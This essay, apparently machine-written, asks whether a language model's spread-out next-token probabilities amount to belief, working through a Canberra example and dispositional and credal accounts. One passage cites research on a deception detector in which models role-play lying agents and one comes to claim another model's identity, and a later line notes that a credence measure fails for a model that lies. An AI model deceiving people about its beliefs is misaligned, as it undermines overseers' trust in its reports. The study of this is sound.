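# When a Low-Confidence Next-Token Distribution Counts as a Language Model's Belief

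## What a next-token distribution tells us about a fact

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers often write that a model knows a fact, believes it, or stores it in certain layers. But when a model is given the opening of a factual sentence, it may rank the right answer above every wrong one and still give it only a tenth of the probability. The rest is split among wrong answers, words such as "the", and many other continuations that each get very little. Whether such a model believes the fact depends partly on what belief is and partly on what the probabilities measure.

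Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gave a deflationary reading of next-token probabilities. On this reading, someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is asking which words are likely to follow them in a vast body of human writing. The same operation completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", although the Shire is fictional. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, accept that models learn by predicting text but call it a fallacy to infer that prediction is all a trained model does. The training task shaped the network, but describing the task doesn't tell us what the network learned to do in order to perform it.

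### From scores to probabilities

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. After a text, the network computes one score for every token in that vocabulary. The score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

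Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user can set. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At a temperature of 1, softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature thus greatly changes the apparent confidence without changing the order of the words.

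A model's output probabilities depend on the temperature, which the user picks, so it is awkward to read the model's confidence from them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1. Training adjusted the network's predictions at that temperature, so those are the probabilities it learned to produce.

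### The capital of Australia

Suppose a model trained only to predict text receives the words "The capital of Australia is". The table shows invented probabilities for the next token at a temperature of 1. For simplicity, each city's name is a single token, although a real model might split it.

| Next token | Probability | Share among the three cities | Logit relative to Canberra's |
|---|---|---|---|
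| Canberra | 0.12 | 50% | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.09 | 37.5% | −0.29 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 12.5% | −1.39 |
| the | 0.22 | | +0.61 |
| a | 0.10 | | −0.18 |
| located | 0.08 | | −0.41 |
| thousands of other tokens | 0.36 | | |

Canberra has 12% of the whole distribution, but half of the probability that goes to the three cities, because 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.09 + 0.03) = 0.5. This half is Canberra's renormalised share, which is the answer's probability divided by the total for all the candidate answers. The share depends on which candidates are included. Canberra's share would rise to 57% without Melbourne and fall if Perth and Brisbane were added.

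A researcher can also compare two tokens by the difference between their logits. At a temperature of 1, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Canberra's logit lead over Sydney is ln(0.12/0.09), or about 0.29, and the logits of other tokens, such as "the" and "located", don't affect it. If a different prompt quadrupled the probabilities of all three cities, to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.12, and took the added probability from other tokens, Canberra's share would still be 50% and its logit lead would still be 0.29. A researcher would therefore record a large rise in confidence when reporting the probability, but no change when reporting the share or the logit lead.

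A program that always picks the most likely token would write "the" here, and the reader would not yet know which city the model would name. A lower temperature does not help. At 0.5, Canberra's share among the cities rises to about 62%, but "the" goes from just under twice as probable as Canberra to more than three times as probable.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. An earlier draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes stacks of 12 to 96 layers or more. At each token's position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer has two kinds of component that read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one. MLP layers, which the textbook calls feedforward layers, transform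 the numbers at each position independently.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so information computed at the word "Australia" can affect the prediction after "is" only if some head moves it there. The residual stream at each position mostly represents the current token in early layers and usually represents the next token near the last layers. Finally, the unembedding multiplies the final state of the stream by a matrix to produce the logits.

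Researchers can examine the steps between a model's input and output in several ways. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Millière and Buckner stress, not that the model relies on it. The blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens in work on GPT-2. This method applies the final unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another text and "measures the effect" (*MicroLens*, 2026). For instance, one could copy the activations at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is" over those at "Australia" in "The capital of Australia is" and see whether "Rome" becomes more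 probable.

### Base models and chat models

The invented model is a base model, which means it has had only the first stage of training, in which a network predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the next word in the training text was "Canberra", the invented model's penalty would be 2.12, and if it was "the", 1.51. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token comes next in the text. The penalty has no separate term for truth. True continuations get a lower penalty where people write them often, but people leave many true things unwritten. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom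 mention that a banana is yellow.

A chat model is a base model trained further on examples of instructions and good replies, and then usually with rewards for replies that people, or a program standing in for them, prefer. Wagner and Abend argue that this training changes what the probabilities ought to look like. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that matches honest reports of past tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, but a model rewarded for correctly predicting one unseen toss should always answer "heads", which means giving that answer a probability of 1. In practice developers also penalise a chat model for drifting too far from its base model, so the probability seldom falls entirely on one answer.

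*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how widely a model spreads its probability with a branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely continuations open to the model at each step. Chat training typically cut this factor to between a half and a fifth of what it had been, and at the start of a reply it fell in some cases from about 12 to 1.2. A probability of 0.12 on the right answer is therefore unremarkable in a base model halfway through a sentence. It would be much more unusual in a chat model that has just been asked a direct question, though even there some of the probability might go to "The" as the start of a full-sentence reply.

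### Why the probability spreads out

Canberra's probability of 0.12 is compatible with very different distributions. Nobody would credit a model with the right answer if it gave Sydney the remaining 0.88. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) separates uncertainty that depends only on the selected token's probability from uncertainty in the shape of the whole distribution. But we can't tell from the shape alone what caused it, and there are at least three possible causes.

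A next-token distribution can be spread out because of doubt about the fact, usually called epistemic uncertainty. This comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where more data can't improve on a 50% forecast. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to text with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a spread there indicates ignorance. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over them. "The capital of Australia is" falls between the two, since only one city is correct but a writer need not name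 a city next.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, using models from 2023 and earlier. Where a small model was unsure of a token, they ran the same text through a much larger one. If the larger model was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Linear probes on the small model's activations could predict when the larger model would be confident, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that a model's internal state carries information about the source of its uncertainty beyond what the spread of the distribution shows. However, the main test was easy because it left a gap between the two classes that excluded borderline tokens, and the method doesn't account for mixtures of the two kinds. The Canberra sentence is such a mixture. A larger model would probably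 also put a good deal of probability on "the", so the small model's uncertainty would be counted as aleatoric even if it was unsure about the city.

An answer's probability can also be low because of wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed that probability can be split between "computer" and "PC" although they name the same thing, so a correct answer with many names may rank below a wrong answer with one. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example. With one prompt, "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15; with an equivalent prompt, they have 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times.

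*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms cannot change the top answer if the total probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. The Canberra example does not meet this condition, because the gap is 0.03 and the probability outside the three cities is 0.76. Some of that 0.76 leads to phrases such as "the city of Canberra", some may lead to "the city of Sydney", and some leads to remarks that name no city. If the longer phrasings favoured Sydney by more than 0.03, Sydney would become the top answer.

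The remaining cause is uncertainty about what kind of text this is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats the probability of a text as an average over the people who might have written it, weighted by how likely each writer is. The words "The capital of Australia is" could come from an atlas, a travel feature, a school essay or a list of common mistakes. Suppose that among writers who put a city's name next, half write Canberra, three in eight write Sydney and one in eight write Melbourne. An ideal predictor of their writing would give the cities exactly the shares in the table, even if the correct capital were recorded somewhere inside it, because its uncertainty would be about the writer rather than the capital.

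Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about the kind of text can be reduced in different ways, though most discussions would class both as aleatoric. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms removes some of the uncertainty about wording but doesn't affect uncertainty about the kind of text. A few words of context can reduce that uncertainty without supplying any information about the fact. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports that a short opening in the style of a chat model makes a base model's branching factor drop quickly. The opening doesn't change the model's weights, so at least part of the earlier spread must have come from uncertainty about what kind of text it was continuing.

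### Belief, credence and location

Philosophers use "belief" to mean either full belief or credence. Full belief is yes-or-no, so a person either believes that Canberra is the capital or does not. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Someone can have a credence of 0.5 that a tossed coin will land heads without believing either that it will or that it won't. In the Canberra example, at least two numbers might be proposed as the model's credence, 0.12 and 0.5. Neither is obviously right, because softmax assigns probabilities to tokens, while a credence concerns a proposition. Choosing one of them would still not settle whether the model has a full belief.

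Whether a model believes something is also a separate question from where the belief is located. A doctor can establish that a patient remembers a telephone number without knowing which neurons are involved. Conversely, a patching experiment may show that changing a layer alters the answer, as causal tracing studies of factual recall have done, without showing whether anything in that layer counts as a belief.

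Three rival accounts of belief could settle these questions. On the dispositional account, believing that Canberra is the capital means tending to respond and act, across many situations, as someone who believed it would. On the credal account, belief is fundamentally a matter of degree, and a model's token probabilities, suitably interpreted, are evidence of that degree. On the representational account, believing that Canberra is the capital means having an internal state that represents Canberra as the capital and that the system uses as such.

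## The dispositional view: belief as a pattern of responses

Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will usually say so when asked, will be surprised to hear a teacher say it is Sydney, and will go to Canberra to visit the national parliament. On the dispositional view, these tendencies make up the belief, whatever goes on inside the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the view's appeal with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about the inside of his head.

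### Acting as if it were so

Two well-known versions of the view define belief by action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply both to AI systems in *AI Wellbeing*. According to Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990), people believe something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were the case. Robert Stalnaker (1984) proposed that believers tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true. For example, if you believe that Parliament is in Canberra and want to watch a parliamentary debate, you will tend to buy a ticket to Canberra. If you hold the same belief but want to avoid politicians, you might buy a ticket to somewhere else.

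Because of this dependence on desires, philosophers who hoped to define belief by outward behaviour alone couldn't say what a believer would do without mentioning what else the believer thinks and wants. They also had difficulty with people whose behaviour doesn't reveal their beliefs, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Most later dispositionalists therefore stopped trying to reduce belief to behaviour and counted private responses, such as silent disapproval, among the relevant dispositions.

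Eric Schwitzgebel's account belongs to this later group. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (manuscript 2000, published in *Noûs* in 2002) starts from the dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions people associate with a given belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes saying that there is, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, concluding that there is beer in the house, and feeling surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief, though how close a match we require depends on why we are asking.

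Feeling surprised is a conscious experience, and a language model may have no conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on Schwitzgebel's account, a system without consciousness could still be a borderline believer if it had the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel suggests writing "belief*" for belief without a commitment to consciousness, but expects that people may drop the asterisk when they speak and just say "belief".

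Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended interpretationism, a close relative of the dispositional view. For Dennett, a system has a belief if attributing it, along with suitable desires and a degree of rationality, predicts the system's behaviour well. He pointed out that we can predict a diver's path through the air from physics and a jogger's rising pulse from what hearts are for. But to predict that a neighbour will board up the windows and stock up on food, it helps to suppose that she believes a hurricane is coming and wants to be safe. Sometimes two different sets of beliefs predict equally well, and Dennett and Davidson hold that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Predictability alone is not enough for belief, as the computer scientist Wilder notes. The system's behaviour must follow from beliefs and goals that make sense together.

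### One prompt among many

The invented distribution after "The capital of Australia is" describes one disposition, to write "Canberra" about 12 times in 100. On Schwitzgebel's account, no single disposition settles whether someone has a belief, so this one can't show whether the model believes that Canberra is the capital.

Suppose that two models both give exactly this distribution, and that a researcher then tries them on other tasks. The results below are invented.

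| Test | Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Complete "Australia's seat of government is the city of" | Canberra | Sydney |
| Reversed question | Complete "Canberra is the capital of" | Australia | Australia |
| Inference | Complete "Most foreign ambassadors to Australia live in the city of" | Canberra | Sydney |
| Choice | Book a flight for someone visiting the national parliament | Canberra | Sydney |

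Model A fits the stereotype well, and a dispositionalist would say that it believes Canberra is the capital. Model B mostly responds like someone who believes the capital is Sydney. It answers the reversed question correctly, perhaps only because "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is a common sentence. The two models differ in what they believe even though they assign the same probabilities after the original prompt.

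The flight booking matters most for Marcus and Stalnaker, who define belief by what the believer does. But Murray Shanahan's objection starts from the fact that a base model can't book a flight.

### Can a text predictor believe anything?

Shanahan argued in 2022 that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would also amount to knowing some corresponding fact, and there isn't one. An encyclopedia also contains the information about Burundi, but we don't mean it literally when we say that an encyclopedia knows something.

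Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, argues that this does not mean, as some readers thought, that a system built on a language model could never have beliefs. The paper describes a series of systems to which the word "belief" applies more and more comfortably. The first is the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. A simple chatbot does behave, but if you ask it whether a nearby pot is full of water, it can't go and look. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot are more like the creatures for which people invented the word, whose behaviour changes when they find things out.

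A dispositionalist can accept nearly all of this. Even the disposition to write "Canberra" 12 times in 100 belongs to the whole system of model, sampling program and temperature setting. The Burundi argument is convincing against anyone who infers a belief from one completion, but it is weaker against a pattern like Model A's. No inference or choice depends on the completion "little", whereas Model A's answers about government, ambassadors and flights fit together as they would for a person who knew the capital. Shanahan could reply that each of those answers is again just a likely string of words. But that describes how the system produces its answers, which on the dispositional view doesn't decide whether there is a belief.

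Philosophers still disagree about whether belief requires contact with the world. Shanahan thinks that belief in its full sense requires some ability to check what one says against the world and adjust to the result. A model that can search the web, discover that it was wrong about the capital and change the booking has some of this ability. A base model finishing a sentence has none. Nearly all its dispositions are also verbal, so at best it matches a small part of the dispositional stereotype for belief.

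Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems that do more than complete sentences have beliefs by Marcus's and Stalnaker's standards. Their main example is a set of characters in a simulated town, each run by a program that stores observations in a text file and uses a language model to make plans from them. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. However, the best candidate for a belief in these agents is a sentence in the text file, so their success is weak evidence about whether a fact in the underlying model's weights counts as a belief.

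### Does "the" hide an answer?

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if you drop the box. Philosophers say the packing masks the glass's fragility. Beliefs can be masked in much the same way. Schwitzgebel imagines Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest. Joe's silence doesn't count against his having the belief, because his stinginess explains the silence.

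No strict rule separates an excused failure of this kind from a real one. Schwitzgebel suggests considering how many other situations the failure is likely to affect. Once the guest leaves, Joe will again behave like someone who knows about the beer. But if Joe denies having beer when he has no reason to lie and understands the question, we expect him to go wrong in other situations too, and conclude that he doesn't know.

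The invented model's preference for "the" could be a mask of this kind. The model may be strongly disposed to name Canberra but also disposed to begin with a phrase such as "the city of". To find out, a researcher can let the model continue after "the" and see which city it names, or use a prompt that calls for a name straight away, such as "The capital of Australia is the city of". If Canberra's probability then rises to 0.9, the original wording was masking a firm disposition. If all three cities instead gain in the same proportion, Canberra is still only slightly more probable than Sydney. Masking can then explain why the cities originally received so little probability, but not why Sydney received almost as much as Canberra.

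The test has a weakness, because adding words to a prompt changes what the model computes, whereas unpacking a glass doesn't change the glass. The longer prompt may resemble a different kind of document, in which different statements about Australian cities are common. A prompt that lists the candidates even includes the right answer, along with the wrong ones.

Schwitzgebel describes a similar complication in human memory, the gradual forgetting of an old telephone number. At first a person can recite it easily, then they need a hint, and later they can only pick it out from a list. At each stage they may be quite sure of the number in one situation and unsure in another, so a single degree of confidence doesn't describe the case well. A model that chooses Canberra from a list but seldom produces the name unaided would be in a comparable state. A dispositionalist would report both results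 and see no need to decide which one reveals the real belief.

### In-between believing

Schwitzgebel's name for such states comes from the paper *In-between Believing* (2001). A person is in between when it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they fail to believe it. One example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to friends, yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all these dispositions, there is no further fact about what Geraldine really believes.

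Geraldine is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, which is different from simply being unsure, as one might be about an election. The difference matters for a model that names Canberra under some wordings and Sydney under others, because several quite different patterns could produce that result.

The model might give two cities nearly equal probabilities under every wording. A small change in the prompt could reverse which city is likelier, and a program that always picks the likelier one would switch its answer. The near-tie looks like ordinary low confidence, which Schwitzgebel also treats as a partial match to the stereotype. As people become less confident, they hesitate more and are less surprised to be wrong. A less confident Joe would say "let me check" before offering the beer.

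Alternatively, the model might give Canberra 90% of the probability it assigns to cities after "The capital of Australia is" but give Sydney 90% after "Australia's capital city is", even though the change in wording is no reason to change the answer. This model would resemble Geraldine and be a good case of in-between believing, because averaging the two results to about 50% would hide the fact that it never divides the probability evenly.

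Other switches in the model's answer shouldn't count against the belief at all. After "Like many tourists, he wrongly thought the capital was", a person who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra would also write Sydney. A researcher therefore needs to check that two prompts call for the same information, and to look at the probabilities under each one as well as the top answer.

Even supporters of the dispositional view can find the category of in-between belief too broad. In *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015), Schwitzgebel admits that the view has trouble explaining what has gone wrong in many of these cases. We want to say that Geraldine is making a mistake, but on the dispositional view, she only matches the stereotype imperfectly. Critics also object that the view describes a pattern of responses without identifying its cause. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional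 stereotypes*, contrasts it with theories on which a belief is whatever inner feature causes the pattern. On such a theory, a model that switches between Canberra and Sydney might have a definite belief that some wordings fail to bring out.

### Consistency across paraphrases

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and influential test of how often models switch answers when the wording changes. The researchers wrote and collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network. "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" should lead to the same answer. They tested BERT and several similar models from 2018 and 2019, which were built to fill in blanks, not to continue a text or hold a conversation. For each relation, they allowed only answers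 of the right type, so a model couldn't respond to the Homeland prompt with "TV".

BERT-large, one of the best of these models, gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 61.1% of the pairs. It gave the right answer under a standard wording for 48.1% of the facts, under every wording for 29.5%, and under at least one wording for 65.7%. So for more than a third of the facts, its answer was right under some wordings and wrong under others. Function words can't have caused this variation, because the restricted list of answers excluded them.

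These results count strongly against crediting BERT with a belief on the basis of one successful prompt. The scores depend only on the top answer, so they can't be used to determine how many of its switches were near-ties and how many were confident contradictions. Consistency is also not enough for belief. Elazar and colleagues included a trivial program that always gave the most common answer for each relation, and it was perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time. The program was consistent because it ignored the subject of the question. A believer's answers would change with the subject and stay the same when only the wording changed.

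Some evidence suggested that knowledge and consistency go together. When BERT-large gave the right answer under at least one wording, its answers across wordings agreed 65.2% of the time, compared with 48.1% for facts it never got right. Further training that penalised disagreement between paraphrases also made BERT more consistent on relations not included in that training.

### From stated probabilities to decisions

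Paraphrases test what a model says. Marcus and Stalnaker would also want to know whether its choices fit what it says, and Smolin and Wilder tested this in nine more recent models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). In a third of their 1,500 cases, a model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In another third, it had to judge whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and in the rest, which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

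For each case, the researchers sent the model 16 separate requests. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. For most of the decisions, the researchers stated the stakes in different but equivalent ways. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins 4 points is therefore worth taking when the probability is above 20%. A model that acts on a stable estimate should make the same decision whether it is offered this bet, told to screen anyone whose risk is at least 20%, or told that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

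Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They call it z, and they assumed that the chance of a "yes" rises with it:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The researchers estimated α and β separately for each type of decision. On new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. If a model's responses were unrelated to one another, no single number could predict them accurately in this way.

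For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. They remained accurate when the researchers tested them on a way of presenting the stakes, or a whole subject area, that they had not used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Weaker models were much less coherent. They often said yes only at a higher probability when "yes" meant placing a bet. This effect was mostly absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

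Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models but not necessarily of early ones. They ranked the models by capability rather than age, so the results don't separate the effect of newer training methods from that of size. They also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A dispositionalist can't easily take that position, because on the dispositional view belief consists mostly of this kind of coherence.

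The study is less informative about the Canberra sentence. Its models estimated uncertain outcomes from information in the prompt, which most people would call judgement rather than memory. They also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the probabilities they reported were numbers in their text, not token probabilities. The study therefore supports attributing beliefs to a capable chat model that answers questions and makes choices, but it doesn't show that a base model's 0.12 for Canberra reflects a belief.

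### Role-play and changeable beliefs

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The weights and the case stayed the same, so a few paragraphs of the model's own text had changed its dispositions.

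Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of humans or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If one sentence in a prompt can change a model's answer from Canberra to Sydney, it is hard to see why either answer should count as the model's own belief.

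Some changes of this kind don't count against the dispositional view. People also change their answers when they learn something or agree to act in a play, and we can usually tell which happened from what they do next. Smith and colleagues found a similar difference in Google's Gemini models. In one set of fictional scenarios, a model might play a secret service agent lying to the President. When the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing and asked about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. But when a prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had probably changed what the model believed about itself.

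A researcher could treat the Canberra case the same way. Suppose a chat model names Sydney while playing a confused tourist. If it books flights to Canberra throughout and names Canberra when the game ends, its answers as the tourist are an excused deviation. If it keeps naming Sydney after the game and books flights there too, the prompt has changed its belief. Smith and colleagues say such tests are harder to run on a model than on an animal. We can usually guess what an animal wants, and so work out what it believes from its actions. With a model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are what it says. They suggest that models which use tools and take actions may be easier to interpret.

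The objection is much harder to answer for a base model. A chat model told to stop role-playing can return to its usual character, but a base model would continue the instruction like any other text. Its answer may vary with the kind of text it seems to be continuing, and no kind of text is better evidence than another of what the model itself believes. Wilder raises the possibility of treating a language model as a platform that can simulate many agents with different beliefs. On that reading, the 0.12 for Canberra is an average over possible writers and need not match the disposition of any one agent.

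## The credal view: degrees of belief read from token probabilities

On the credal view, belief comes in degrees, and "believing" something roughly means having a high credence in it, though how high is a separate question. The view seems well suited to language models, which use softmax to calculate a probability for every possible next token. But credences attach to propositions, not tokens, so a supporter of the view needs a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a rule, the Minimal Assent Connection.

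### From "yes" to a credence

An unfinished sentence about Australia's capital leaves a model free to continue with almost anything. Hofweber and colleagues ask a question instead, "Is it the case that p?", where p can be any proposition, and start from the probability that the next token is "yes":

cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

Here cr(p) is the model's credence in p. The more confident a model is that Canberra is the capital, the more probable "yes" should be, other things being equal. The method uses only probabilities the model already computes, and it treats every proposition the same way.

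Suppose that after "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" the invented model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.40 over other replies. The first formula makes its credence 0.45. In general this method gives too low a figure, because a model can also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". A researcher could tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but that would change the text the model is continuing. Hofweber and colleagues prefer to leave the question alone and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which they call assent sequences:

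as(p) = the sum of P(s | "Is it the case that p?") over every assent sequence s

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that none of the other replies in the example is an assent or a denial, so as(p) stays at 0.45. This is still too low. Some of the 0.40 may go to replies such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this", which have nothing to do with whether the model thinks Canberra is the capital. A credence of 0.45 would suggest that the model leans against Canberra, although it is three times as likely to agree as to disagree. The last repair is to add up the denials in the same way, as ds(p), and leave everything else out:

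cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

This is a renormalised share, like Canberra's share among the three cities. Its advantage is that agreement and disagreement are the only two candidates, whatever p is about, whereas Canberra's share depended on whether the researcher remembered to include Perth. Listing every way of agreeing is laborious, so Hofweber and colleagues suggest an approximation that counts only "yes" and "no". How close the approximation comes to the full figure may vary from model to model.

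They set two limits on the method. It measures what they call revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. It also leaves out replies in which a model comments on its own certainty, such as "I doubt that", because if those replies helped determine the model's credence, checking whether its expressions of doubt match that credence would be partly circular.

### What makes the number a credence

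The formula yields a number for any system that produces "yes" and "no" with some probability. Hofweber and colleagues give two reasons for calling the number a strength of belief. One is that a higher number should mean that the belief is harder to give up when new evidence comes in. The other is that, for some models at least, the same standards of rationality apply to the numbers as to human credences.

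Probability theory requires the credences in p and its negation to add up to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because the two figures come from separate questions. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is the capital and, when asked the negative question, 0.50 that it isn't. The philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 what is wrong with such a pair, with an argument that can use the Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if false), so lower is better.

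| Credence that Canberra is the capital | Credence that it is not | Score if it is | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.813 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

The second pair, which adds up to 1, is more accurate whichever city is the capital. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth is, but no coherent set has such an alternative. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument to models whose training rewards truthfulness. They exclude base models, which they think have no beliefs. A base model learns from text that contradicts itself, and it may predict such text well while giving "yes" a higher probability than "no" on both questions.

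Two studies tested how coherent models are. *Latent Coherence* (2026) used the law of total probability. If a patient has a 30% chance of an infection, and a fever is 80% likely with the infection and 10% likely without it, the chance of a fever must be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. Seven frontier models differed about 4.5-fold in how well their judgements obeyed this law. Persistent violations were specific to particular items, were unrelated to how long a model reasoned, and tended to occur where the answer was also wrong. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were rarely exactly coherent, but that small adjustments were generally enough to make them so. On the whole these results favour the credal view, since scattered numbers unrelated to belief would need large adjustments.

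### Two figures for one model

The invented model has a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked directly. When it completed "The capital of Australia is", Canberra received 0.50 of the probability assigned to the cities. Both figures are renormalised, and both come from the same weights at the same temperature.

The two figures may differ because the question supplies the name and so tests recognition, while the completion tests recall, as with the half-forgotten telephone number. That would give us no reason to treat either figure as the credence. Alternatively, the model may tend to say "yes" to whatever someone asks it, which a researcher can check by asking about the other cities. Suppose the formula gives 0.75 for Canberra, 0.56 for Sydney and 0.19 for Melbourne. These credences add up to 1.5, but they should add up to no more than 1 because Australia has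 only one capital. Dividing each by 1.5 gives about 0.50, 0.37 and 0.13, almost exactly the shares from the completion. In that case, the tendency to say "yes" could explain the whole difference between 0.75 and 0.50.

Hofweber and colleagues could accept those figures as the credences of an irrational believer, since their definition doesn't require coherence. But such a permissive definition can't distinguish a model that half-believes three incompatible things from one that has sensible credences but tends to say "yes". A researcher would need evidence other than the formula, such as the model's choices, to tell them apart.

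### Keeling and Street's doubts

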